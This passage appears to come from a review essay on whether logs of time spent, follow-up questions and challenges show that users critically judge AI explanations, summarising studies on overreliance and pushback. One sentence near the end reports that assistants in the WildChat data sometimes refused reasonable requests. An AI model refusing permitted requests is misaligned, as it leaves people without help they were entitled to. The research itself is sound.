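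But people often switched to the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Among people without experience of AI, those who received text switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and 73.3% of cases where it was wrong, so a switch was almost worthless as evidence that the AI was right (likelihood ratio 1.05). People with experience did better with text, switching in 51.1% and 36.9% of cases respectively, but with bar charts they followed the AI more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers compared these small groups after the fact, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. The formats that held people's attention longest did not reliably help them tell good advice from bad.

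In cases of disagreement, the time spent on the advice was not significantly related to switching, but people who had spent longer on their first choice were significantly less likely to switch. Spillner and colleagues suggest that these people had become attached to their answers. They may also have had better grounds for them, but this can't be determined from the time spent.

### Studies in which longer viewing went with success

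Other researchers found that people who took longer did better. Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, studied 97 students with no programming background. An AI system translated requests such as "Return the name of the airport with code 'AKO'" into database queries, and the students judged whether the result was correct. Each student made 30 judgments and learned after each one whether it was right. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three kinds of explanation.

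| Explanation | Average time per question | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's confidence score | 17.22 s | 60.44% |
| The score, with important words highlighted | 18.04 s | 59.89% |
| Both, with each step of the query in plain English | 36.05 s | 60.85% |

The step-by-step explanation doubled the time people spent but barely changed their accuracy. All three groups scored only slightly above the 57% that someone would get by accepting every answer. If a company replaced confidence scores with step-by-step explanations, it would log twice as much "engagement", but its users would catch no more errors.

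Yet when Rai and colleagues sorted individual judgments by time, longer ones were generally more accurate, especially on the hardest questions. The trend was clearest for people who saw highlighting or steps, but those who saw only the confidence score were less accurate when they took longer. Rai and colleagues think that these students invented their own ways of judging, which were slow and inaccurate. The score gave them little help because it was above 95% even when the AI was wrong. The paper plots these trends but doesn't estimate their strength.

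Towers and colleagues showed 100 participants explanations of how AI agents were playing the video game Ms. Pacman and asked them to identify which of four goals, such as eating dots or staying alive, each agent was pursuing. A hidden timer recorded how long each answer took. The correlation between a person's total time and their accuracy was 0.325, so time accounted for about 11% of the variation in accuracy. This correlation is weak but unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of 100, although Towers and colleagues treat it as negligible.

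The relationship mostly disappeared in a comparison of right and wrong answers. For three of the four types of explanation, right answers took about as long as wrong ones. For the fourth, which described only the agent's next move, right answers took longer. That result is shaky, because testing four types makes a chance difference more likely. The type of explanation mattered far more than time did. People who watched a video from the agent's training in a similar situation were right 53% of the time, and those who saw a map of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent were right 22.5% of the time. Guessing would have given 25%. Looking at a map for longer is unlikely to help when it points people towards the wrong goal.

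Differences between the studies partly explain these seemingly contradictory results. In the dropout study, people could answer from the table alone, so they had little need for the explanation. The database students could not read the query and saw only a sample of the records, which made the explanation one of their few ways to spot an error. They also received feedback, so they could learn what to look for.

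The studies also compared different things. Towers and colleagues compared people, and someone who takes longer over everything may be more conscientious. The accuracy table from the dropout study compares decisions, and a decision that takes longer is often a harder one. In the same data, conscientiousness can produce a positive correlation between time and results among people while difficulty produces a negative one among decisions. Rai and colleagues pooled every judgment by every student, which mixes the two comparisons.

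### What else makes a time long

In a tightly controlled experiment, Lage and colleagues measured how an explanation's format affects response time and accuracy. They recruited 900 people and analyzed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions. Participants used sets of rules to work out which meals or medicines would suit various aliens, a subject chosen so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Adding new concepts to the rules increased response time by up to about 20 seconds, and making the rules longer increased it by about 10. Neither change significantly affected accuracy. Participants had been told to put accuracy before speed, so they probably stayed accurate by spending longer on the more complex explanations.

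Persuasive writing can also slow people down. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people spent much longer on explanations written to be extremely persuasive, but they did not make noticeably better decisions. A designer who judged explanations by time spent would have chosen the extremely persuasive version. Explanations also made people follow the AI more often, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

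Confusion also increases the time users spend on an explanation, and it may explain why the students who saw only a confidence score did worse the longer they looked. Slow reading also adds time. A user working in their second language might need a minute for a text that a native speaker reads in 20 seconds, and a system that measures engagement by time spent would rate the second-language reader as three times as engaged. Distraction can add further time, particularly outside the laboratory.

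In the tutoring study by Conati and colleagues, students chose whether to open explanations, and the time they spent on them varied widely. Of the 30 students who could ask for explanations and received at least one hint, 24 opened an explanation. They looked at explanations for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, with a standard deviation of 39.18 seconds and a range of 0.65 to 140 seconds. Students with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, looked for longer. This could mean that they regulated their learning better, or that they liked reading about how the software worked.

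The explanations told students why the software had given a hint, for example because they had pressed the reset button too often. They did not cover the subject the students were learning, an algorithm for solving constraint problems. Students who opened explanations achieved 49% of their possible improvement on the final test, compared with 45% for students who had no access to them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A student who glanced at an explanation for less than a second and returned to the algorithm may have made a sensible choice.

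### What else makes a time short

Six of the 30 students never opened an explanation, and Conati and colleagues asked them why. Some found the hint clear enough on its own. Others said they did not need the hint or preferred to get on with the task. One had found the hint useless and expected the explanation to be no better. All six would have a time of zero, so this measure would not distinguish students who understood a hint from those who dismissed it.

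Expertise can be a better reason for spending little time on an explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care doctors wore gaze-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation with four explanations on a nearby screen, and then confirmed or changed their doses. Some of the recommendations were dangerous.

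The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was dangerous, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations when the advice was dangerous and 75 when it was safe, a difference too small for a study of this size to establish. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also reports that, in a simulation, doctors paid more attention to unsafe advice than to safe advice, but no more attention to the explanations. They also stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones.

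The doctors may have recognised a dangerous dose from their training, without needing the AI's reasons. If so, an indicator based on time spent on explanations would have missed their checking, as it misses Irene's. Nagendran and colleagues also found no correlation between how much the doctors looked at an explanation and how useful they said it was, or between how much they looked at the screen and how far they followed the advice. With so few doctors, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

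Eye tracking may be more useful when researchers measure how users look at the evidence instead of the explanation. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* makes this argument about reading chest X-rays with AI, where what matters is whether the reader goes back to the image after the AI has given its opinion. Returning to the image is closer to checking than a long look at the AI's text is, although researchers still have to infer what the reader was looking for.

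### Rapid guessing in educational tests

Researchers in educational testing have worked on a similar problem for nearly three decades. Students who have nothing to gain from a test sometimes click an answer without reading the question. Researchers try to detect this behavior, called rapid guessing, by setting a time threshold for each question and treating any faster answer as a guess. They can then remove the guesses or calculate the share of questions on which a student made an effort.

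*Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* uses a common rule that counts an answer as a guess if it takes less than 10% of the average time for the question, with the threshold capped at 10 seconds. If students take 50 seconds on average, the threshold is 5 seconds. The rule is deliberately cautious, to avoid counting real attempts as guesses. Other methods base the threshold on two overlapping humps in the distribution of times, or on the point at which answers become more accurate than chance.

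Testers can use accuracy to check whether fast answers are guesses, which they can't do with a log of reading times alone. Guesses on a question with four options should be right about a quarter of the time, so if very fast answers do much better than that, many of them are not guesses. The dropout study had two options, so guesses should be right about half the time. First choices made in under two seconds were right 65.4% of the time, as often as slower ones, so it is hard to dismiss them as random clicking.

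The check sometimes shows that no threshold will work. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* examined 11 questions that students answered by using a simulation. Only two had anything close to a usable threshold, which would have flagged one student on one question and eight on the other. On most of the questions, many very fast answers were correct. A short time can also come from an accidental click. *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* (Persic-Beck, Goldhammer and Kroehne, 2022) separated accidental clicks from guesses by looking at what students did after a two-second block on the answer button.

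Even where thresholds work, they make mistakes, because some guessers are slow and some people who try are fast. *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test* compared nine methods, using each person's basic reaction time to decide which answers were really guesses. The methods misclassified between 8.0% and 9.6% of answers from Finnish speakers, and between 8.7% and 16.4% of answers from people with other first languages. A single threshold may therefore not work equally well for all users of a chatbot.

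Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, avoided the problem of not knowing who guessed by simulating the answers. They drew the times for guesses and for real attempts from two overlapping distributions, so they knew which was which and could find the best possible threshold. In one set of conditions, 10% of answers were guesses and the guessers glanced at the question first. For every 1,000 answers, the best threshold had these results on average:

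| | Faster than the threshold | Slower than the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 guesses | 44 | 56 |
| 900 real attempts | 4 | 896 |

A fast answer is much stronger evidence of a guess than a slow answer is of effort. Fast answers appear in 44% of guesses and about 0.4% of real attempts, a likelihood ratio of about 100. Nearly all real attempts are slow, but so are 56% of guesses, so the likelihood ratio for slow answers is only about 1.8. When Holopainen and colleagues made the guesses much faster, so that the two groups overlapped less, that ratio rose to about 8. People who skim an explanation are probably more like the slower guessers, because they look at the text before moving on.

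### What time can rule out

The same asymmetry applies to explanations, except that a user can check an AI system's claim without reading the whole explanation. On a test, students can earn a correct answer only by working on the question, so a very short time nearly always means that they did not try. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read, so a user who had it on screen for two seconds did not read all of it. They may still have compared the answer with something they already knew, or stopped after the one figure they needed.

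A long time rules out even less, since Tom had the explanation on screen for 40 seconds without checking anything.

Variation in how long a person spends may be more informative about regulation than the amount of time itself. *The Skilled, the Knowledgeable, and the Motivated* analysed how students in several countries divided their time in a computer-based reading test. Students spent longer on harder tasks, and skilled readers spent more time both overall and on the relevant pages. *Automatic for the kids* reviews studies of problem solving in which people who took longer were more successful, particularly on harder problems. It interprets the extra time as effort that adapts to difficulty, which is close to what regulating inquiry means.

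Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study also adapted, spending nearly twice as long when the AI disagreed with them. This is a sensible use of effort, since a disagreement means that at least one of the two is wrong. But in roughly one in six of the cases where the AI agreed with a participant's first choice, both were wrong, and participants usually moved on quickly in such cases. Under a score that rewarded slowing down at disagreements, they would count as good regulators even though they passed over the mistakes they shared with the AI.

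## Follow-up questions

Follow-up questions often show what the user wanted to know, so they seem to be better evidence of inquiry than pauses, for which the log records only a length. Researchers can count follow-ups, sort them by type, or check whether each one builds on the previous answer. These measures can give conflicting results for the same conversation, and each can rise without any increase in inquiry.

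### Number, kind and connection

Suppose Tom and Maya are sharing a screen when the chatbot recommends the train. Tom asks whether it is sure, and it says it is. He asks "Really?" and it repeats the recommendation. Then he asks whether it could be briefer, whether the brief version could sound friendlier, and whether it could turn that into a text message for his sister. Maya takes the keyboard and asks whether the fuel cost covers the drive home too.

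Tom asked five questions, but he had already accepted the recommendation, and no likely reply would have changed his mind. Maya asked only one, about a specific way one figure could be wrong, and the answer may change one of the totals she is comparing. Counting questions would rate Tom far above Maya. Checking whether each question depends on the previous reply doesn't correct this, because all of Tom's do. Classifying questions by type works better, although "Are you sure?" could be mistaken for a request for evidence.

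| Kind of question | Example | Possible use in an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | Does the fare include a seat reservation? | Settles what the claim is before testing it |
| Why | Why is the train cheaper? | Brings out the reasons |
| Why not | Why not take the coach? | Compares the answer with an alternative |
| What if | What if three of us share the car? | Tests whether the answer depends on an assumption |
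| Asking for evidence | Where does the fuel price come from? | Gives the user something to check |

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, used a similar list to decide which explanation a chatbot should give about an AI system's loan decisions. A "why" question could produce a ranking of the applicant's details by importance, and a "what if" question let the user change those details and see the new prediction. However, questions with the same form can have different purposes. A user who asks "Why not take the coach?" may be trying to consider every option or complaining about trains.

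Even counting questions requires deciding what to include. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, extracted 75,543 apparent questions from the assistant's side of one public collection of chatbot conversations. They discarded nearly a third, mostly because the questions were part of quizzes, role-play and other text the chatbot was writing, and were not addressed to the user. Users' messages pose the same problem. Someone who pastes in an exam paper can add twenty question marks, while "Explain the fuel figure" is a request for an explanation but has none.

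### More messages, same understanding

If follow-ups reflect inquiry, we might expect people who send more of them to understand more. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver et al., 2025), people learned about a board game, black holes or the human sleep cycle by chatting with a language model for up to 15 minutes. The researchers told the basic version of the model only to act as an explainer, and told the enhanced version to also keep checking what the user understood and adapt its explanations. After filtering, they had data from 277 participants.

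| Average result | Basic version | Enhanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's queries | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Length of conversation | 12 min 26 s | 13 min 25 s |
| Correct answers about the topic | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct answers on applying it | 67.0% | 69.5% |

The enhanced version produced more activity but no detectable gain in understanding. Participants in both groups rated their understanding of the topic much higher afterwards, by about the same amount.

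Some of the extra queries were probably replies to the chatbot's questions. Fichtel and colleagues appear to count every participant message as a query, and the enhanced model asked participants more questions about what they knew. Participants in that group also made more informative statements, as people do when they answer questions. With an indicator based on message counts, these replies would have counted as signs of curiosity.

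Participants who showed a high level of engagement could also earn a bonus of £1.50. The bonus probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups, since both could earn it, but it makes eight or nine messages a poor guide to how much people ask without one. The time limit may have hidden a larger difference, because the average conversation in both groups came within three minutes of it.

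Scores were also more spread out in the enhanced group, which the averages don't show. More people in that group did very well on the comprehension test, but more also did badly. Fichtel and colleagues take this as a sign that the enhanced version helped some participants. They may be right, but the same data would suggest that it hindered others.

Within the enhanced group, participants who gave more explanations of their own tended to understand the topic better, but the correlation was weak (Kendall's τ = 0.16). In a random pair of participants, leaving ties aside, the one who had explained more would also have the higher score about 58% of the time. Putting an idea into one's own words may improve understanding, or people who already understand may find it easier to explain. Either way, a count of questions would not include these explanations.

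### Choosing what to ask

Both groups in Fichtel and colleagues' study could ask whatever they liked, so the study can't show what people gain from being able to ask questions. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared people who could choose questions with people who could not. The AI model in that study used attributes such as age and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first guessed the answers for several people without help. In a learning phase, they then saw the model's predictions with explanations. Finally, they tried to guess the model's prediction for each person in the first set.

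During the learning phase, one group chose questions from a prepared list, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one attribute changed, and read the answers in a chat window. The other group received all the answers at once in a written report. The group that chose questions predicted the model's output significantly better afterwards (p = 0.004). The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of this group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the report group about 65% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the model, so self-ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

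Mindlin and colleagues suggest that people process explanations more deeply when they have to decide what to ask. That would make choosing a question a small act of regulation. But the chat also gave information in short pieces, while the report gave it all at once, and short pieces might help even if someone else chose them. A third group given the same answers one at a time, in a fixed order, would have distinguished between these two explanations.

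The researchers also analysed only 107 of their 200 participants. One of their filters removed people who justified their final answers with an attribute the researchers had invented, which had no effect on the predictions. These people may have been inattentive, or they may have tried and failed to understand the model. If one format confused more people in this way than the other, removing them could have distorted the comparison.

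To see which questions helped, Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 people in the chat group who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more questions, especially about the effect of changing a single attribute. They typically began by asking which attributes mattered most and then examined individual ones, whereas those who improved least more often went straight to individual attributes. This suggests that the order of questions may be informative as well as their number. The evidence is weak, because comparing extremes exaggerates differences and a broader search for correlations with final understanding found nothing significant in the chat group. Both sets of people rated single-attribute questions the least useful, even though those who improved most had relied on them.

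### Conversation and overreliance

Understanding how a model works is different from knowing when to disagree with it. An experiment by He and colleagues tested both with 306 people who judged ten loan applications. For each application, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's prediction and made a final decision. The AI was right 70% of the time.

One group received predictions without explanations. Another could open five types of explanation on a dashboard, and a third could get the same explanations from a chatbot by pressing buttons. A fourth group used a version of this chatbot that drew attention to the reasons participants had given for their first decision. The last group could type any question because a language model ran the conversation.

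| Help with the AI's prediction | Average time in study | Final decisions correct | Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 22 min | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 65% | 29% |
| Chatbot with buttons | 52 min | 67% | 23% |
| Chatbot that referred to the user's reasons | 45 min | 64% | 26% |
| Language-model chatbot | 62 min | 63% | 11% |

He and colleagues report in their summary that the conversational interface gave people a better understanding of the AI system and more trust in it than the dashboard did. But their detailed results show that both advantages were slight and neither was statistically significant.

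The overreliance was much clearer. When the AI was wrong, people without explanations kept a correct first answer more than half the time, but people with a dashboard or a chatbot did so less than a third of the time. The explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, and every group averaged below the 70% people would have scored by copying the AI.

Users of the language model spent the longest in the study and gave up correct answers most readily, significantly more so than dashboard users. The difference from users of the chatbot with buttons was smaller, and the study does not establish it. He and colleagues added the language-model group as a follow-up to their planned comparisons, so the result is more exploratory.

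This group also scored significantly worse than the other explanation groups on a measure of how well participants understood the AI's use of the applicant's details. The measure compares the three details participants named as most important to their own decision with the AI's ranking, so a low score could mean that someone had their own reasons rather than that they misunderstood the AI. But people with good reasons of their own should have been harder to mislead, and this group was the easiest to mislead.

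He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. A fluent reply to one's own question could easily produce this feeling. In support, they found that people who felt they understood the system, trusted it and found its explanations useful tended to rely on it too much. But the experiment didn't test the cause directly. People who already trusted the system might have given it higher ratings and followed it more often.

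A log of questions from this study would need careful interpretation because participants with a chatbot had to open at least two types of explanation in each conversation before they could continue, though they learned of this rule only if they tried to move on too early. Someone who opened exactly two may have wanted both or may only have wanted to get to the next loan. The fourth group's chatbot also connected the conversation to each user's earlier reasoning, a connection researchers might look for in a good follow-up, but it did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with the ordinary chatbot.

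### Which questions go with learning

Conversations between people provide some evidence about which kinds of question accompany learning. In *Explain with, rather than explain to*, Fisher, Rohlfing and colleagues (2025) analysed 20 dialogues in which one adult told another about unfamiliar animals, foods, tools and musical instruments. They discussed each object partly while it was present and partly while it was absent. The listeners asked between 9 and 73 questions each, with an average of 29. Afterwards, the listeners took a test in which they decided whether a spoken name matched a picture.

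The researchers sorted the questions into six kinds and compared the number of each kind with the listener's recall score. Recall correlated significantly only with the number of questions asked about an object's name while the object was present, such as what it was called or how to spell it (rₛ = 0.60). Questions about facts, functions and personal experience showed no significant correlation.

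The correlation of 0.60 comes from only 20 listeners, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. A sample this small can't reliably distinguish it from the correlation of 0.35 for name questions asked without the object. Fisher and colleagues think that hearing a name while looking at the object makes it easier to link the two, which is plausible, but a larger study is needed to test it.

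The test covered only names, and the listeners knew this in advance. Those who asked about names may have been regulating their learning well by asking about what they would need. If the test had covered what the objects were for, the same questions might have been a distraction. A scoring system that always ranks "why" above "what is it called?" would penalise some people for asking what they needed to know.

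A study in *Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue* (Cao, Shigyo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the number of questions people ask a chatbot while learning does carry some information. Before designing a learning tool called CausaDisco, the researchers asked 26 adults to study an article about non-fungible tokens, which are digital records of ownership. Participants could ask a chatbot about the article and stopped when they felt they understood it. They then took a quiz marked out of ten.

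The researchers sorted the questions by subject and by strategy and published a tally for each learner, apparently counting some questions under more than one heading. The tallies correlate with quiz scores at about 0.5, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores. This correlation is fairly strong, but interest in the subject could have led people both to ask more and to learn more. There were also large exceptions, such as one learner with a tally of 21 who scored 5.5 and another with a tally of 8 who scored 8.5.

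The interviews help explain such exceptions. One participant who asked few questions said they didn't want to ask superficial ones and needed time to process the article first. This person scored only 5, so needing time to think may not be the whole explanation, but another learner who asked just as few questions scored 7.5.

Another participant admitted to using questions to avoid being corrected: "I sometimes keep tweaking my prompts until ChatGPT gives me what I expected". Such a series of questions is closer to what Peirce described as clinging to the opinion one already holds, though it could look like persistent inquiry because each question builds on the last answer. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to analyse the whole conversation and examine whether the user's questions could have led to an unwelcome answer.

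### Who thought of the question?

In the cases so far, the user had to choose or write the question, but many chatbots now suggest follow-up questions that the user can send with one click. CausaDisco shows four suggested questions after every answer. It generates them using Aristotle's four causes: what a thing is made of, what form it has, what brings it about and what it is for. The user can click a question, edit it first or type a different one.

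Cao and colleagues tested CausaDisco with 36 people, each of whom studied one topic with it and another with tools of their choice. Participants averaged 6.97 exchanges with the chatbot in CausaDisco and 4.08 with their chosen tools. They also felt they understood the material more deeply with CausaDisco. They scored 2.00 on the multiple-choice questions with CausaDisco and 2.25 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the short-answer questions they scored 5.06 with it and 4.56 without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

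The system may therefore have helped a little with the harder questions, but it is far more certain that activity increased than that learning did. CausaDisco also included a map of the main concepts and a diagram of the user's earlier questions, so the suggestions may not fully explain either result.

One participant liked being able to learn "without having to rack my brain thinking up questions myself". This is reasonable, since asking good questions is hard for someone who doesn't yet know the subject, as a participant in the earlier study pointed out. Suggested questions can show a beginner what there is to ask. They may also prompt reflection, as another participant reported stopping to consider the logic behind them. But posing a good question comes first on Clark and colleagues' list of what inquiry requires, and here the system was doing much of that work.

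Suggested questions affect all three measures. They raise the count because clicking takes less effort than writing. They determine the mix of kinds, since a system built on the four causes will offer questions about purpose whether or not the user would have thought of any. They also usually build on the previous answer, because the system writes them in response to it. In CausaDisco's diagram, clicking several suggestions in a row produces a long branch of connected questions, which could look like a user pursuing a line of thought.

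Suggestions can make follow-up questions much weaker evidence of regulation. In the earlier invented example, follow-up questions appeared in 80% of regulated sessions and 50% of the rest, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.6. If suggestions raised these figures to 90% and 80%, the ratio would fall to about 1.1, and seeing a follow-up question would raise the probability that the session was regulated from 30% to only about 33%. This could happen even if the suggestions helped some users think.

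Chatbots can also influence users by asking them questions. Borah and colleagues studied this in four public collections of conversations, including one in which people wrote the assistant's replies. They compared what users wrote after questions meant to encourage thought, such as questions about the user's assumptions, with what users wrote after routine questions, such as whether the chatbot should continue. They matched the cases by topic, type of model and features of the earlier conversation, although some differences remained.

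In the three collections with real chatbot replies, users expressed curiosity 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points more often after the thought-provoking questions, as judged by another language model. But they were not consistently more likely to ask a question, doing so about 2 points more often in one collection and 3.5 points less often in another. When the researchers followed a separate sample for five further messages, they found no clear difference at any point.

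Borah and colleagues also counted words associated with reasoning, such as "why" and "how". Users wrote more of these words after thought-provoking questions, but people naturally use them when replying to a question about their assumptions. The researchers also divided users into thirds by how much they had used this language in the message before the chatbot's question. In all four collections, the estimated effect was largest in the most engaged third, at 0.21 to 0.32 extra reasoning words per message. The estimates are associations reported without margins of error, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, a thoughtful reply may reflect both the chatbot's question and the user's existing interest.

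A follow-up question is better evidence about the user when the log records whether they typed it, edited a suggestion or clicked one. A question typed without a suggestion shows at least that the user thought of it, and an edited suggestion shows what they added. Even a click can be informative if the system varies the order of its suggestions, as He and colleagues did with the example questions in their language-model chatbot. A user who consistently chooses questions about evidence, wherever they appear on the list, is not just clicking the top one.

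But choosing a good question is easier than thinking of one. If the chatbot had suggested "Does this include the drive home?", Tom might have clicked it out of idle curiosity and discovered the mistake. His answer would have improved, and the log would contain the same question Maya asked, but he would not have noticed that anything was missing before he clicked. A user who reads all four suggestions and closes the chat may have lost interest or, like Irene, may already know enough to stop.

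## Challenges to explanations and rejected advice

Tom could keep an explanation on screen for 40 seconds and ask five questions about it without considering that it might be wrong. Someone who tells the chatbot that it forgot the drive home is much more likely to have considered that possibility. To object, a user has to hold a different view from the system's and prefer it to the fluent answer already on the screen. Accepting is quicker, so people rarely object by accident. In Stanovich's terms, something at the reflective level has held back the easy response. A researcher can also read the objection and check whether it identifies a real mistake.

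This makes challenges the most promising of the three indicators. But a user who challenges an explanation may have formed the opposing view by checking the explanation, or may have held that view before reading it.

### Four acts that look alike in a log

Researchers often group together acts that take very different amounts of thought.

| Act | Example | What the user puts forward |
|---|---|---|
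| Objecting to a reason | Telling the chatbot that it left out the drive home | A specific fault that anyone can check |
| Objecting to a conclusion | Saying that driving must be cheaper | A rival answer, perhaps with no reason |
| Overriding advice | Driving to the wedding anyway | A decision, which may have other grounds |
| Asking "Are you sure?" | Typing those three words | Nothing |

Maya found a fault in the chatbot's reasons but still accepted its conclusion. Software that recorded only whether users followed the recommendation would miss her checking. Tom might believe every figure in the explanation and still override the advice, driving because he wants to bring his dog. Asking "Are you sure?" can express real doubt, but it relies on the system that made the claim to check it.

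### How often users question AI systems

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) reports the largest count so far, based on 489,283 AI answers, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations from users who had opted in. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified 28.7% of these replies as checking or challenging.

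"Checking" here means asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation, so it includes "Are you sure?". "Challenging" means disputing the answer or proposing another, so it covers both objections to reasons and objections to conclusions. Overriding doesn't appear because the records end with the conversation. Someone who looks up a claim elsewhere, finds it is right and moves on counts as accepting it.

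The 28.7% figure probably overestimates how often people question what they read, because it leaves out every answer that received no reply and because people may be more likely to share conversations in which they argued with a chatbot. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checking and challenging labels in a sample, but the study did not measure how many such replies the classifier missed.

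Some of these challenges had little to do with explanations. When people were looking for information, they tended to respond to refusals with challenges more than checks, and a user who disputes a refusal hasn't necessarily found a mistake. The assistant's sourcing may also have affected how often people checked. Almost a third of the answers invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address, so a user who wanted to see the evidence often had to ask for it. Biswas and Lin also found that checks and challenges were concentrated in certain conversations, so a challenge may reflect the person or the subject as much as the particular answer.

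Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its model Claude during one week in January. It counts users as questioning the model's reasoning when they ask Claude to explain its rationale, which they can do without disagreeing. Users did this 5.6 times as often in conversations where they refined their work over several exchanges, but those conversations also tend to be longer, which gives people more chances to ask.

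When Claude produced something such as a document, an app or a piece of code, the share of conversations in which users questioned its reasoning was 3.1 percentage points lower, and the share in which they checked facts was 3.7 points lower, even though they refined the work more often. Anthropic suggests that polished output may look finished, but also that users may be testing it outside the chat. Running code is a better test than asking Claude why it wrote it that way, but the conversation would not show that the programmer had run it.

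### Overreliance, underreliance and discrimination

These counts don't show whether users questioned the right answers. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. A user can reduce either one simply by objecting more or less often. Discrimination measures whether the objections go where they should:

discrimination = P(challenge, given AI wrong) − P(challenge, given AI right)

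In an invented example, Priya and Sam each review the same 100 AI outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Each of them challenges 20.

| | Priya | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs challenged | 15 of 20 (75%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Right outputs challenged | 5 of 80 (6.25%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Discrimination | 0.69 | 0 |

An indicator that counts challenges would rate Priya and Sam as equally engaged. But Priya responded to the quality of each output, while Sam would have done as well by choosing 20 outputs to challenge at random. A challenge from Priya is therefore strong evidence of an error, with a likelihood ratio of 12, while one from Sam is no evidence of an error.

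Someone who challenges everything scores 0, as does someone who challenges nothing, so challenging more often doesn't in itself raise the score. But the measure doesn't account for time spent. Priya would get the same score if she had spent an hour on each output, including the obvious ones, which would be poor regulation.

To calculate discrimination, researchers also need to know which outputs were wrong. They know this in an experiment with seeded errors, but people mostly ask a chatbot about things they don't already know, and the company running it has no record of which answers are wrong either. Even with such a record, the score is hard to estimate when the system is reliable. If an AI system is wrong 2% of the time, a user will see only about 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. With so few errors, someone who challenges at random, as Sam does, could easily score anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2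 by chance.

### An estimate from real conversations

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) comes close to measuring discrimination in ordinary use. Huang selected WildChat conversations in which a user had stated a position and the assistant had then explicitly disagreed or agreed with it. One language model identified replies in which the user pushed back, and a language model also judged whether the assistant's position was correct. Pushback included "Are you sure?", which Biswas and Lin count as checking, so the rates in the two studies aren't comparable.

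| What the assistant did | Pushback when it was right | Pushback when it was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user | 19.3% | 23.8% | 0.05 |
| Agreed with the user | 7.2% | 12.2% | 0.05 |

Users pushed back after 20.5% of the assistant's disagreements with them and 8.2% of its agreements, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. They also pushed back more when the assistant was wrong than when it was right, but the difference was smaller, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 when it disagreed and 1.7 when it agreed. Pushback in these conversations was therefore better evidence that the assistant had contradicted the user than that it had made a mistake.

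The true discrimination may be higher than 0.05. Errors in judging correctness would shrink the measured difference in pushback between right and wrong answers, and the two models that judged correctness agreed only moderately. When Huang used the second model's judgments for a sample of disagreements, pushback was 14% when the assistant was right and 27% when it was wrong, which gives a discrimination of 0.13, still far below Priya's score. The comparison was also added to a study designed for another purpose, and "wrong" sometimes meant that the assistant had refused a reasonable request.

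The study mainly set out to find whether language models can stand in for users in tests. When the assistant had disagreed, one GPT-based simulator given the same conversations pushed back in 21% of cases where the assistant was right and 49% where it was wrong. When the assistant had agreed, the figures were 16% and 58%. The simulator even corrected claims it was supposed to be defending. In a trial on simulated users like these, a challenge-based indicator would seem to track errors well, but it would track them less well with real people.

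### Agreement and switching

Many experiments record how often people agree with the AI system, or how often they change their answer after seeing its advice, but neither rate measures judgment. Priya and Sam both accepted 80 of the 100 outputs, so they have the same agreement rate. The agreement rate also rises when users and the system reach the same answer independently, as they will on easy cases.

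Measuring switching excludes those coincidences, but it doesn't distinguish changes from wrong to right from changes from right to wrong, and both were common in the student-dropout study. To learn about judgment, researchers have to report the two separately, which again requires knowing the correct answers.

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* when they classified the measures used in 82 studies. Six studies measured how much people's predictions changed after an explanation, and four measured how often people agreed with the system or how far their view of its output shifted. Some of the studies described this as reliance, but the reviewers classed it as "explanation power", meaning persuasion, or the capacity of the reasons to make a user accept the prediction.

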